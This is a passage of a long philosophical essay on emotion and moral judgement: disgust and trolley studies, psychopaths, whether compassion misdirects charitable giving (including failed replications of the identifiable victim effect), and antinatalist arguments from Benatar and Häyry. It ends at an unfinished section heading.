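People who are easily disgusted tend to make harsher moral judgements. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, found a correlation of 0.23 in data from more than 72,000 people. This doesn't show that disgust causes the harshness, and the correlation may have little to do with disgust in particular. According to *Reevaluating Moral Disgust*, sensitivity to many other feelings also predicts people's moral judgements, and disgust sensitivity also predicts judgements that have nothing to do with right and wrong. *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (2025) describes a further disagreement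 among researchers, still unresolved, about whether wrongdoing makes people physically disgusted, since people who call it disgusting may only be using the word.

These results refute the idea that a passing feeling from any source can easily change what people think is wrong, but they don't refute sentimentalism in general. As Landy and Goodwin point out, people may have had emotional reactions to the acts themselves that nobody measured. Someone who reads about a man stealing from his blind mother may be so angry with him that a bad smell makes no further difference to their judgement.

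### Trolleys and brain damage

A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, you can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, you can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people would turn the trolley but not push the man, although either act would save five people and kill one.

In 2001, Joshua Greene and colleagues ran two experiments, each with nine people, scanning their brains while they considered dilemmas like these. When a dilemma involved harming someone in a close, personal way, areas associated with emotion were more active, and areas associated with working memory were less active. People who approved of such harm also took longer to answer, as if they first had to overcome a feeling. Greene later argued that a quick emotional response makes people refuse to push the man, while slower reasoning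 favours saving the larger number.

A 2009 reanalysis by Jonathan McGuire and colleagues undercut the evidence from response times, because the delay disappeared once they left out a few dilemmas in which almost everybody had rejected the harm. The scans can't show whether the emotion came before the judgement. If a woman works out from her bank statement that the bank has overcharged her, a scan might pick up her anger even though she reached her conclusion by arithmetic.

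Studies of people with brain damage can provide better evidence about causes. In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues gave similar dilemmas to six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low behind the forehead. People with this damage usually show much less compassion, shame and guilt than others. The researchers compared them with 12 people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 who had none. In one dilemma, enemy soldiers will find and kill a group of people in hiding unless somebody smothers a crying baby. The patients were more willing than the others to approve of harming someone in hard cases like this. Their answers were much like everyone else's when the dilemma involved no personal harm, or when the harm was plainly selfish.

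This is the best evidence in the debate that something like compassion affects moral judgement. But it comes from six people and one kind of dilemma, and the patients still made mostly the usual moral judgements. They also still had emotions. In another experiment, patients with this sort of damage were more likely than other people to turn down unfair offers of money, perhaps because the offers made them angry. So the study can't show what someone with no emotions would think about smothering the baby.

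### Psychopaths and conventional rules

Psychopaths also feel little guilt or compassion, so if these emotions are necessary for moral judgement, psychopaths shouldn't be able to make moral judgements. Their behaviour doesn't show whether they can, because someone can steal while knowing that stealing is wrong, so researchers have to ask them what they think.

Elliot Turiel and his colleagues found that even children of about three distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. A small child will usually say that hitting someone would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, but that interrupting would then be fine. In 1995, James Blair put questions of this kind to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in secure hospitals. Only the other offenders drew the distinction. Many philosophers and psychologists concluded that psychopaths only repeat what other people call wrong.

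Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, argues that the results don't support this. In a follow-up study by Blair's own group, psychopaths did rate moral offences as more serious than conventional ones, though they still didn't distinguish them in other ways. They also tended to say, mistakenly, that breaking a conventional rule would be wrong even if somebody in authority allowed it. Someone who didn't understand morality might be expected to make the opposite mistake and say that hitting people is fine if the teacher allows it. Blair suggested that the psychopaths hoped to be released and wanted to show how well they had learned the rules.

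In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to rule out this kind of pretence. They gave 109 prisoners a list of acts and told them that members of the public had judged half of these wrong even if no rule forbade them. The prisoners had to pick that half, so nobody could do well by calling everything wrong. Their total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they performed, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did.

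The experiment suggests that psychopaths know which acts other people consider morally wrong. A sentimentalist can reply that knowing this isn't the same as thinking the acts wrong, just as an anthropologist may know which foods are taboo on an island and see nothing wrong with eating them. But this reply also weakens the sentimentalist's case. If psychopaths' answers about rules don't show what they think, Blair's results can't show that psychopaths make no moral judgements.

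Eggers finds stronger support for sentimentalism in a study of two people whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex was damaged very early in life. As adults, they considered social dilemmas only from their own point of view. But they also had trouble planning and had never properly learned social rules, so a lack of feeling may not have been their only problem.

### How sentimentalists and rationalists read the evidence

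Prinz thinks that moral judgements consist of emotions, because this best explains all these findings. On his view, to judge that a theft was wrong is to feel something like anger at the thief, or guilt if you are the thief. He argues that emotions are necessary for moral judgement, because people with emotional deficits judge badly, and sufficient, because changing people's emotions changes their judgements.

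Eggers replies that emotions can affect beliefs that aren't emotions. Fear may lead a passenger to overestimate the chance of a plane crash, but her estimate is still a belief. The two halves of Prinz's case also rely on different emotions. Researchers usually explain psychopaths' moral failings by their lack of empathy and compassion, whereas the experiments that changed people's judgements used disgust, anger and happiness. Prinz can't easily reply that moral judgements consist of compassion, because he has argued that morality doesn't depend on empathy or feelings like it.

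Shaun Nichols defends a more moderate sentimentalism in *Sentimentalism naturalized*, arguing that emotions contribute to moral judgement but that learned rules contribute independently. This fits the findings on patients with brain damage fairly well, because they could still apply ordinary rules and differed from others mainly in the hard cases. Nichols explains the close match between our rules and our feelings partly by cultural evolution. A society is more likely to keep a rule against something that upsets people, just as it is more likely to keep table manners that forbid disgusting behaviour.

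The rationalist Joshua May argues in *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018) that people reach moral judgements mainly by reasoning, much of which is quick and unconscious. People who would turn the trolley but not push the man seem to care whether a death is a means of saving the others or a side effect. They may apply this principle without being able to state it, just as speakers put adjectives in the right order without being able to state the rule. May also points out that psychopaths are impulsive and slow to learn from their mistakes, so their moral failings may come partly from bad reasoning.

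In *What is sentimentalism?*, Kauppinen (2019) accepts May's argument that psychologists have exaggerated the influence of feeling on moral judgement. But he thinks May counts too many kinds of thinking as inference, and that many of the sentimentalists' main arguments still hold. Hume, for example, thought people had to use reason to find out what someone had done and why before they could properly approve or disapprove. If noticing that the man on the footbridge would die as a means to an end counts as moral reasoning, Hume could agree that moral reasoning is common and still say that the disapproval comes from feeling.

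Part of the disagreement is about which judgements count as moral. Sauer and Hindriks (2020), in *The Mark of the Moral*, propose that a norm is moral only if we could justify it to everyone, which they think rules out most norms based on disgust. They put such norms in a separate domain, ethics. If they are right, many of the experiments weren't about moral judgement. A rule against causing pain for fun would probably pass their test, so compassion may be more relevant to morality than disgust is. But their definition also makes rationalism easier to defend, because it excludes many of the judgements in which feeling seems most important.

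Eggers concludes that there is no compelling evidence that emotions are necessary or sufficient for moral judgement. He thinks the results are compatible with the rationalist view that moral judgements are beliefs, perhaps about which feelings or desires are justified. People might use their own feelings as a rough guide to what they ought to feel. This is a fair account of the experiments, but it is nearly as hard to test as the theories it opposes. If disgust makes a man judge more harshly, a sentimentalist can say that his judgement is partly disgust, and Eggers can say that the disgust influenced his belief.

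### When a cause counts against a judgement

Even if psychologists proved that emotion causes every moral judgement, rationalists could still say that this describes how people make moral judgements and not which judgements are correct, as Eckl and Deininger (2024) point out in *A Tempered Rationalism for a Tempered Yuck Factor*. A child may know that seven eights are fifty-six only because of a song, but the answer is right, and she could check it by counting.

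Knowing what caused a judgement can still give someone a reason to doubt it. Philosophers call an argument of this kind a debunking argument, and for emotions it goes like this:

1. An emotion caused this judgement.
2. That emotion is unreliable in cases like this one.
3. So the fact that someone made this judgement is no evidence that it is true, and we should discount it.

Suppose a woman condemns a colleague's remark and then learns that a hypnotist had made her feel disgusted by the word "often", which the colleague used. She should discount her reaction, because she would have felt the same about any remark with that word in it. The remark may still have been wrong, but she needs some other reason to think so.

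Only the second premise gives a reason to doubt the judgement. If the hypnotist had led her into a mistake in reasoning instead, she would have just as much reason to think again, though no emotion was involved. And if an emotion is reliable, learning that it caused a judgement is no reason to doubt the judgement. The woman in the hospital felt compassion because a man was in pain and couldn't reach his bell. If he had only been snoring, she would probably have felt nothing. So learning that compassion led to her judgement wouldn't show that she was wrong to fetch the nurse. The first premise would be enough if emotions were never reliable, but that claim is a broader version of the second premise, and none of these experiments comes close to proving it.

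To show that an emotion is unreliable, we usually need some idea of what the right answers are. This is easy with the bitter drink, because everyone agrees that what you have drunk makes no difference to whether shoplifting is wrong, but much harder with the footbridge. Greene and the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer have argued that people refuse to push the man because humans evolved to recoil from close-up violence, and that we should discount this reaction because closeness doesn't matter morally. Selim Berker replied in 2009 that the brain scans add nothing to this argument, because it depends on the claim that closeness doesn't matter. Slote would reject that claim, since he thinks it is worse to kill someone face to face than from the air, and brain scans couldn't show that he was wrong.

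The same emotion can also be reliable about one thing and unreliable about another. Eckl and Deininger discuss the Belgian Blue, a breed of cattle so muscular that vets deliver more than 90% of the calves by caesarean. A visitor to a farm might be disgusted by the animals' bulging veins, but that disgust is no evidence that breeding them is wrong. If she is disgusted because farmers deliberately breed cows that can hardly give birth, she is responding to something that matters. If she finds it difficult to tell which of these is bothering her, she could ask herself whether she would mind as much if the cows looked ordinary and still needed the operation.

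May doubts that debunking arguments can discredit large areas of morality. He argues that a debunker would have to find something that has a large effect on moral judgements but is clearly irrelevant to them. The bad tastes used in disgust experiments, for example, are irrelevant but have little or no effect, while a factor that does have a large effect, such as whether an act hurts somebody, is relevant to the judgement.

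This doesn't protect every judgement that comes from compassion. People may feel more for a sufferer who is attractive, nearby or easy to picture, and studies of donations have examined how much this affects giving. Suppose the woman in the hospital hurried to fetch a nurse for a handsome patient and hardly noticed a plain one who was groaning just as loudly. She would have reason to discount her view of who needed help first, but not her judgement that the handsome man was in pain and ought to have a nurse.

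## Whether compassion misdirects help

Bloom and Crisp think feeling often misleads people about who needs help first, so money and care go to whoever is easiest to feel for. Psychologists have tested this claim by letting people decide who moves up a waiting list or how to spend a few dollars on charity, but some of their most famous results haven't held up.

### A place on the waiting list

In *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (1995), Batson and colleagues set out to show that compassion, which Batson calls empathy, can lead people to act unjustly. In one of their two experiments, students listened to an interview with Sheri Summers, an invented ten-year-old with a fatal illness, waiting for a drug that would make her more comfortable. The students could move her into a group that would get help immediately, but then children with a stronger claim would wait longer. Before the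 interview, the researchers told some students to stay objective and others to imagine how Sheri felt. A third of those who tried to stay objective moved her into the group, compared with nearly three-quarters of those who imagined her feelings.

In the other experiment, students decided which of two workers would get the better task. Those who felt compassion for one worker were more likely to favour that worker, yet they agreed with the other students that playing favourites was less fair and less moral. So compassion gave them a motive to do something they thought was worse, without changing their minds about what fairness required.

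Compassion for Sheri was fitting because she was seriously ill, but the students had listened to only one child on the list. Like Herman's helper at the museum, they responded to one person's trouble when the right decision also depended on other people.

The instructions make the result harder to interpret. In 2020, William McAuliffe and colleagues published a meta-analysis of experiments in which researchers told people to imagine a suffering person's point of view or to stay objective, and then measured their compassion. People who tried to stay objective felt less compassion than people given no instructions, but those who tried to imagine the sufferer's point of view didn't reliably feel more. If the same was true of Batson's students, those who imagined Sheri's feelings behaved much as they would have without instructions, and the others were fairer because they were holding back their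 compassion.

This supports Bloom's view, since it suggests that ordinary compassion is partial and that some detachment reduces the partiality. It fits less well with Persson and Savulescu's proposal that people direct their empathy on purpose, but the experiments don't refute it. The participants had a sufferer in front of them, and most people feel something for such a person without being told to. Deliberate effort may matter more with people one would otherwise never have thought about.

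### One girl and millions of people

Charities often ask for money with a photograph of a single child. They are relying on the identifiable victim effect, the reported tendency to give more to one known victim than to unnamed or numerous victims. In the best-known demonstration, *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid people five dollars to fill in a survey, then let them donate some of it to relieve hunger in Africa. People who read about Rokia, a starving girl from Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43.

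Small and colleagues also tried teaching people about the effect before asking them for money. These people gave less to Rokia but no more to the victims described by statistics, so the lesson reduced the total given. If this result were reliable, it would count against the hope that people will help more wisely once they know how their feelings mislead them.

The identifiable victim effect reported in *Sympathy and callousness* may not be reliable. FORRT's database of replications lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Maier, Wong and Feldman, and records it as a failure. They found no such effect. Whether people read about Rokia or the statistics explained 0.0% of the variation in how much they said they would give, and the data were compatible with at most about 0.3%. They also found no sign that teaching people about the effect made a difference, though there was no effect for the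 teaching to correct. However, their participants made only hypothetical donations, whereas the participants in 2007 gave real money.

The rest of the evidence was already weak. In 2016, Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found a correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. The correlation was close to zero in the three largest experiments, including one with 12,802 participants, where it was 0.004. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same results and found signs that researchers had published successes more readily than failures. After allowing for this, they estimated the correlation at 0.002.

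Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov reported a more specific effect in 2005. They told Israeli students about either one sick child or eight who needed an expensive drug, and showed some students names, ages and photographs. The students were most willing to give when they saw these details about a single child. The details made no such difference when there were eight children.

In 2019, researchers repeated the experiment online with 2,003 Americans, of whom 1,835 remained after exclusions. They used the same photographs and asked participants to imagine donating part of a five-dollar payment. Participants offered about three dollars on average. Showing eight children instead of one, or giving the children's names, made no reliable difference to the donations or to how much compassion or distress participants reported. The five-dollar limit may have hidden some differences in donations, because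 many participants offered the full amount, but it can't easily explain why the compassion ratings didn't differ.

*What works to increase charitable donations?* (Saeri, Slattery and colleagues, 2022) reviews 21 earlier reviews, covering 1,339 studies, and lists emphasis on individual beneficiaries among the better-supported ways to raise money. But a review of reviews inherits their faults, including any bias towards published successes. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) describes a newer review by René Bekkers, who finds that replications of studies on giving tend to show weaker effects than the originals.

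These failures remove much of the experimental support for Bloom's claim that empathy works like a spotlight. They weaken his examples from public life less, because the experiments changed a few lines and a photograph in an appeal that people read once. Voters in Massachusetts heard about Willie Horton's victims repeatedly, and a story heard that often may affect policy even if a name on a leaflet hardly affects donations.

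### Whether concern keeps up with the numbers

The Americans who offered the same amount for eight children as for one weren't favouring a single victim, but they also took little notice of how many children there were. The appeal asked for $500,000 in both cases, so each dollar would have done eight times as much good when there were eight children. Participants could reply that they offered what they could afford. That explains why they didn't offer eight times as much, but most had money left over and could have offered a little more.

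Some psychologists think people give less as the number of victims grows, an effect they call compassion fade. In this phrase "compassion" means helping, not the feeling. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 41 studies, Marcus Butts and colleagues found that people were less willing to help larger groups of victims and also helped them less. People also expected helping a larger group to feel less rewarding and to achieve less.

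There are two main explanations for why a crowd moves people less than an individual does. One is that people can picture an individual clearly but a crowd only vaguely. The other is that they expect a large disaster to upset them or cost them too much, so they hold back their feelings. If the second explanation is right, people help less because they are avoiding compassion, and advising them to feel less would make little sense. They might do better with the kind of warm concern that Singer and Klimecki tried to teach, if it made other people's suffering easier to face.

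People's response to the number in need also depends on whether they can compare appeals. In an experiment by Christopher Hsee and colleagues, people who saw two appeals side by side were willing to give twice as much to save 200 polar bears as to save 100. People who saw only one appeal offered about the same for either number. Without a comparison, it is hard to know whether 200 polar bears is a lot. Butts and colleagues left such side-by-side comparisons out of their analysis. In a 2022 study by Garinther and colleagues, people who saw several appeals with different numbers of victims gave more to the larger groups.

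*Compassion for all* (Meier, 2023) looked for the same pattern in real donations. Meier collected 64,024 appeals from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia on GoFundMe, a fundraising website where visitors see many appeals at once, and used software to count the people in each main photograph. He compared appeals of the same kind with similar descriptions, because an appeal for a football team will show more people than one for a sick child and may also attract different sums. In most of the analyses of appeals that showed up to twelve people, each additional person was associated with about $25 more in donations. The results for all appeals together were mixed, but none of the 256 analyses in his main comparison showed a significant fall in donations.

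This is good evidence that crowded photographs don't put donors off, but weaker evidence about how the number of victims affects donors. Meier himself suggests that parents raising money for a sick child should show the whole family, but the donation still pays for one child's treatment. The photographs might also affect donations for other reasons, such as a family looking more trustworthy than a person alone.

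Compassion doesn't seem to shrink reliably as the number of victims rises, but it doesn't grow in proportion either. In the American replication, people who read about eight children felt no more compassion than people who read about one. It isn't a mistake to feel deeply sorry for one dying child, but someone who judges how much is at stake by the strength of her feeling will go badly wrong, because eight deaths are much worse than one and may feel the same.

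### Favouring people like oneself

The same replication also varied the children's nationality, which Kogut and Ritov's original experiment hadn't done. Some participants read that the children were American, and others that they were Russian. Those who read about Russian children offered less, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and reported less compassion by about the same amount. They also felt less responsible for helping. This is just the sort of partiality Crisp worries about, since the Russian children were equally ill and needed the same drug.

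In *Factors impacting effective altruism*, Chan and Feldman (2025) repeated four older studies of giving with 1,403 Americans and found a larger preference for one's own group, of about half a standard deviation. So this preference has replicated much better than the effect of a name and a photograph.

Physical distance seems to matter less than people often assume. Researchers who combined 132 studies found no significant overall difference between appeals for causes that seemed close and those that seemed remote. Physical closeness had a modest effect, and social closeness had a stronger one. An American may therefore feel more for an American stranded in Moscow than for a Russian down the road.

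None of this proves that compassion causes the partiality. Participants who felt less compassion for the Russian children also felt less responsible for them, and the feeling of responsibility may have come first. Someone might think that Russians should look after Russian children and feel less compassion as a result. People can also be partial on principle, since a man can follow a rule of giving only to charities in his own country without feeling anything.

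Many poor decisions about charity have little to do with compassion. Chan and Feldman's participants preferred charities that had spent less in the past, though money already spent needn't affect what a new donation will achieve. They also liked to divide their money among several charities instead of giving it all to the one that would do the most good. These choices seem to reflect mistakes in reasoning, or perhaps a wish to be fair to the charities, and people who felt less compassion could easily make them too.

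Whether partiality is a mistake depends on one's moral theory. Slote thinks we have stronger obligations to people close at hand, and nearly everyone thinks parents may favour their own children. But the American participants had never met either child, and had only nationality as a basis for favouring the American one. Most defences of partiality rely on friendship, family or a shared life, and extending them to a stranger of the same nationality would take a further argument.

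### Effective altruists and organ donors

If compassion is always narrow, people who go out of their way to help strangers should have little of it, or at least be good at ignoring it. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*. They studied 119 effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good with a donation, and 65 people who had given an organ, nearly always a kidney, to a stranger. They compared both groups with 176 people who belonged to neither.

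Peter Singer, whose work helped inspire the movement, had already written that effective altruists didn't strike him as especially empathetic, at least in the sense of sharing people's feelings. He quoted a pianist, Rachel Maley, who said, "Numbers turned me into an altruist."

Law and colleagues gave all participants a long online survey. They measured compassion by asking participants to rate their own empathic concern, and reasoning with problems, some of which had a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants also chose 16 times between a charity that does a great deal of good and one that does less. The table compares the two groups with the controls.

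| Measure | Effective altruists | Organ donors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of income given to charity (controls: 3.7%) | 15.6% | 10.5% |
| Self-reported compassion | No clear difference | Higher |
| Recognising emotions in written statements | Worse | No clear difference |
| Problems with a tempting wrong answer | Better | Worse |
| Other reasoning problems | Better | Better |
| Choosing the more effective charity | More often | More often |
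| Saying that effectiveness matters | More | Less |

Peter Singer's impression was roughly right. Effective altruists reason unusually well about such problems and seem to have about as much compassion as other people. More surprisingly, the organ donors chose the more effective charity more often than the controls did, although they said they cared less about effectiveness. They were also more willing than the effective altruists to give up money so that other people, including distant ones, could have a larger amount. Their compassion was not confined to people they knew, since they had given part of their bodies to strangers.

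The researchers then tested whether the more compassionate members of each group helped more impartially. They combined several questionnaires into a single score for what they call empathy, and did the same for reasoning. Among effective altruists and organ donors, people with higher empathy scores chose the effective charity more often, after allowing for their reasoning scores. People with higher reasoning scores also chose it more often, after allowing for empathy. Neither score reliably predicted this choice among the controls, though controls with higher empathy scores gave more of their income to charity and thought it more important to help people regardless of closeness. Higher empathy scores were not associated with significantly less generous, impartial or effective helping in any group.

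One result from the controls is more favourable to the critics of empathy. Among people who reasoned well, those with higher empathy scores attached more importance to effectiveness, while the pattern was reversed among people who reasoned badly. Hume and Smith would have expected something like this, since they thought sympathy needs correcting by a wider view. But the analysis was exploratory, one of 21 of its kind that the researchers ran, so a few of the patterns may be due to chance.

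Law and colleagues conclude that arguments against empathy may be misguided, but their data don't quite support this. The questionnaires behind the empathy score measured compassion, awareness of one's own emotions, and freedom from the callousness and impulsiveness typical of psychopaths. None of these is the same as feeling another person's pain, which is what Bloom objects to. He could say that the most admirable people in the study had the concern for others and the clear head that he recommends.

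Earlier brain scans of organ donors are harder for Bloom to explain. When donors watched a stranger in pain, their brain activity resembled their response to their own pain more closely than other people's did. If this overlap is a sign of shared pain, the donors felt more of it than most people do, and it didn't stop them from making a great sacrifice to help strangers. This doesn't show that the shared pain led them to donate, since they might have been just as willing if they had felt only concern.

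The comparison also shows only which traits go together, not what would happen if someone became more compassionate. The donors were few, because such people are rare, and the effective altruists had volunteered through the movement's own forums and social media. People who give away a sixth of their income may also describe themselves as caring because they like to think they are. Still, if compassion generally narrowed the help people give, there should have been some sign of it among those with higher scores, and there was hardly any.

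### Whether reasoning does better

People can work out by reasoning, but not through compassion alone, how many children a charity treats for a thousand pounds. They may not act on the answer, however. Caviola, Schubert and Greene (2021), in *The psychology of (in)effective altruism*, observe that many people choose a charity as they would a restaurant, by what appeals to them. Even when researchers tell them that another cause would do more good, they tend to stay with the one they like. Observers also think better of a donation motivated by emotional connection than of one based on comparing results.

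Donors may know that colleagues are likely to respond more warmly to a gift to a children's hospice than to one for deworming tablets. According to *Does maximizing good make people look bad?* (2025), people reminded of their reputations were more likely to support causes that arouse empathy but achieve less for the money. Part of what looks like misdirected compassion may therefore be a wish to seem compassionate, which Schopenhauer would have called egoism.

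Ignorance also explains some of the waste. Many donors judge a charity by how little it spends on administration, though one that spends more may save more lives per pound. In some experiments, people who learned that low administrative spending doesn't guarantee better results gave more to the charities that achieved most, and they didn't have to care any less to do so.

Reasoning may help people decide where to give without making them give more. Among the effective altruists in the survey, those with higher reasoning scores more often chose the better charity, but they gave a smaller share of their income and volunteered less. Law and colleagues suggest that good reasoners may think harder about what else they could do with the money. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* reports that effective altruists who agreed more strongly with principles of impartial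 helping didn't give more to effective causes when they had to choose, but those whose moral concern extended to a wider range of beings did.

This would not have surprised Butler, who thought people need feeling as well as knowledge. But an argument can sometimes move people as much as a photograph can. In 2020, Matthew Lindauer and colleagues gave some people a version of Peter Singer's argument that if you ought to ruin your shoes to save a child from drowning in a pond, you also ought to give up a little money to save a child far away. They showed other people a picture of a single child in need. The argument and the picture each raised more money than no appeal, and neither did significantly better than the other. Combining them didn't raise significantly more than using one alone.

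Lindauer's argument relies partly on feeling, since the reader has to imagine a child drowning. Nearly everybody would feel compassion for that child at the edge of the pond, and the argument gives them a reason to extend it to a child they can't see. It gives a reader who doesn't care about the child in the pond no reason to care about the other one.

Unlike many donors, the woman choosing between the flood appeal and the famine appeal had both in front of her. If only the flood appeal had come through her door, she might have given to it without wondering whether anyone needed the money more. Seeing the two numbers together, as the people offered 100 or 200 polar bears did, let her recognise that the famine threatened many more people without feeling less for her neighbours. She also had to care enough about the larger group to send the money.

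## Compassion as a reason not to have children

Famine victims are already suffering when people feel compassion for them. A couple who both carry the recessive gene for a disease may give compassion for the child as their reason for not conceiving, but that child will exist only if they do conceive.

Schopenhauer suspected that most people would choose not to have children if they thought about it calmly. In an 1851 essay, he imagines that sex is neither a need nor a pleasure, so people have children only after purely rational reflection. He asks whether the human race would continue, or whether people would feel so much compassion for the next generation that they would spare it "the burden of existence".

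Schopenhauer joins reason and compassion here, though he usually keeps them apart. In his example, reflection only replaces sexual desire, which otherwise leads people to have children before they have thought about what the children's lives will be like. It doesn't produce the compassion. Because he regards pleasure as mere relief, he expects a reflective person to find little that offsets the suffering. Someone who thinks happiness is good in itself could reflect just as calmly and decide to have children.

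Antinatalism is the view that it is wrong, or at least unwise, to bring new people into existence. The philosopher Matti Häyry (2024) notes in *If You Must Give Them a Gift* that Schopenhauer seems to have taken life's misery as given and didn't advocate antinatalism as such.

### Benatar's asymmetry

The best-known antinatalist, David Benatar, argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a serious harm. One of his arguments is that human lives are much worse than people think. *Benatar's Anti-Natalism* (Piller 2022) focuses on another, which compares a person's existing with her never existing. In the table, "pain" and "pleasure" stand for anything that is bad or good for her.

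| | She exists | She never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

Benatar thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Never existing is therefore better than existing with respect to pain, and no worse with respect to pleasure. Since an option that is better in one way and worse in none must be better overall, Benatar concludes that it would have been better for each of us never to have existed. The argument would apply even to a long, happy life in which the only misfortune was a stubbed toe.

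Benatar defends the asymmetry by pointing to other judgements it would explain. For example, people think they have a duty not to create a miserable child, but no duty to create a happy one. He also appeals to our feelings. We are sad for people suffering in a distant country, but when we hear that an island is uninhabited, we aren't sad for the happy people who might have lived there. Benatar treats both reactions as fitting, and so as evidence that the absence of happy people isn't bad.

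These reactions support only half of the asymmetry. If absent pain is good even when nobody exists, people should also be glad about the miserable islanders who were never born, but hardly anyone is. A simpler explanation is that people feel nothing for those who never exist, whether they would have been happy or miserable.

Feelings about extinction are awkward for Benatar too. Piller mentions David Attenborough's sadness about the northern white rhino, which has no males left. An antinatalist who cared about rhinos would be glad that they will soon feel no more pain. Attenborough's sadness doesn't refute Benatar, because he may be sad about losing a magnificent species rather than for the rhinos that will never be born, but anyone who counts feelings as evidence has to consider it.

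Piller's main objection is that the argument relies on two different standards. He illustrates this with Kierkegaard's remark that you will regret it if you marry and regret it if you don't. A single man who wants company may think he would be better off married, but once married he may miss his freedom and think the opposite. Whether marriage would be better for him depends on whether we judge by the concerns he has now or by those he would have as a husband.

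The difference is greater with existence, because nothing is good or bad for someone who never exists. If Piller's house burned down, this would be bad for his wife and their two children, but not for a third child they never had, and winning the lottery wouldn't be good for that child either. By the standards of someone who exists, avoiding pain counts in favour of non-existence and losing pleasure counts against it. If we suppose instead that she doesn't exist, neither counts. Piller argues that Benatar judges pain as if she exists and pleasure as if she doesn't. Anyone who did the reverse could conclude that existence is always a benefit, even for a man whose life was agony apart from one small pleasure, and Piller rejects both arguments.

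This is a convincing objection, since Benatar says he is asking what is better for the person, not what would make the world better. Piller can also explain why people have no duty to create happy children. A miserable child would have a complaint about having been born, but if a couple don't have a happy child, nobody exists to complain. If Piller is right, whether a life is worth starting depends on how much good and bad it will contain, and parents can't know that in advance.

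### Häyry's rule of caution

Häyry once thought this uncertainty was reason enough not to have children. His short article of 2004, *A rational cure for prereproductive stress syndrome*, opens with a joke diagnosis of people whose main symptom is an urge to have children, but the argument is serious:

1. It is irrational to choose something that can realistically lead to the worst possible outcome.
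2. Compared with staying childless, having a child always carries a real risk of that outcome.
3. So it is irrational to have children.

Häyry bases the first premise on maximin, a rule from decision theory for choosing the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Not having a child has a value of zero, because nobody gains or loses. A child's life may have a positive value, but it may also have a negative one. Häyry points to people who have sued their parents or doctors for "wrongful life", some of whom sincerely think they would have been better off never having been born.

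Häyry's separate moral argument is that it is wrong to cause avoidable suffering, and every child will suffer at some time. He adds that parents are gambling with someone else's life, and that the probability of a terrible life "does not necessarily matter", so long as the possibility is real. Even so, he doesn't reproach parents. In *Are some controversial views in bioethics Juvenalian satire without irony?* (2022), he explains that preaching to them would probably cause suffering and achieve nothing.

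The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published the article and three replies to it. Søren Holm answered that accepting a small chance of the worst outcome is irrational only if maximin is the only test of rationality. Rebecca Bennett was inclined to agree that having a child is usually irrational, but denied that it must be immoral and suggested that such irrational choices help make human life valuable. Sahin Aksoy argued that nothing can be good or bad without existence, and that every life is worth living if the only alternative is non-existence.

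Holm's reply is the best of the three, because someone who always followed maximin could never cross a road. Rebecca Bennett concedes more than she needs to, since parents who reject maximin have not yet been given a reason to think they are irrational. Aksoy is right that nothing good can happen to someone who doesn't exist, but neither can anything bad, so this doesn't show that every life is worth living.

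In *Procreative Generosity*, Häyry (2023) replies to the point about roads that people cross them because they need to get to work, and the drivers and pedestrians who put one another at risk all have such needs, whereas nobody needs to come into existence. This real difference shows that a couple who stay childless don't deprive a child of anything, but not that they would do wrong to take a tiny risk with a child who would very probably be happy.

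Häyry now allows that the 2004 rule may be "too categorical", and in *Children into this world?* (2022) he says that people needn't avoid every minuscule risk. He tells people not to have a child if they already believe that its life would be unacceptably bad. But the couple might believe this only because the laboratory had swapped the samples. They would be consistent if they took his advice, even though no child of theirs would have been in danger.

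He has also written that it would be "unwise and unkind" to expose new people to the risks of life. The phrase appeals to both prudence and compassion, as Schopenhauer's question did. It also raises the problem of whom a couple are being kind to by not having children.

### Whether vegans should stay childless

Joona Räsänen has argued that people who give up animal products to prevent unnecessary suffering should, for the same reason, give up having children. Austin-Eames (2024), in *Should vegans have children?*, sets out two versions of the argument. In the utilitarian version, factory farming is wrong if animals suffer more from it than people would from going without meat. Having a child is likewise wrong if the child would suffer more than its parents would from staying childless. Räsänen finds this plausible, partly because the child would suffer over a whole lifetime, while the parents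 would be childless for only about the last three-quarters of theirs.

Austin-Eames replies that a utilitarian has to count happiness as well as suffering. Factory-farmed animals spend short lives in cramped spaces, often with trimmed beaks or docked tails, and have very little happiness to make up for it. A healthy child whose basic needs are met may well have more happiness than suffering. The parents' happiness counts too, and people who badly want a child may be much worse off without one.

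The other version of the argument is about rights. Räsänen thinks parents treat children as mere means to an end, as farmers treat animals, because people have children mainly to satisfy their own wishes. Austin-Eames answers that parents can want a child and still care about its interests. For example, many people would rather not become parents if they learned that their child would suffer terribly from a congenital condition. He adds that vegans don't oppose everything that causes avoidable suffering. A slightly lower speed limit would prevent some injuries, but few vegans think the present limit is wrong.

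Vegans can therefore have children without contradicting themselves, provided they care about happiness as well as suffering. Austin-Eames limits his claim to children who are likely to be healthy, and the couple can't assume theirs would be. But veganism may help them in another way. A woman who stops buying chicken doesn't rescue any bird now in a shed. At most, her decision leads a farmer to breed fewer birds next year. She feels compassion for chickens that would have suffered if he had bred them, and most people don't find that puzzling.

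### Compassion for someone who will never exist

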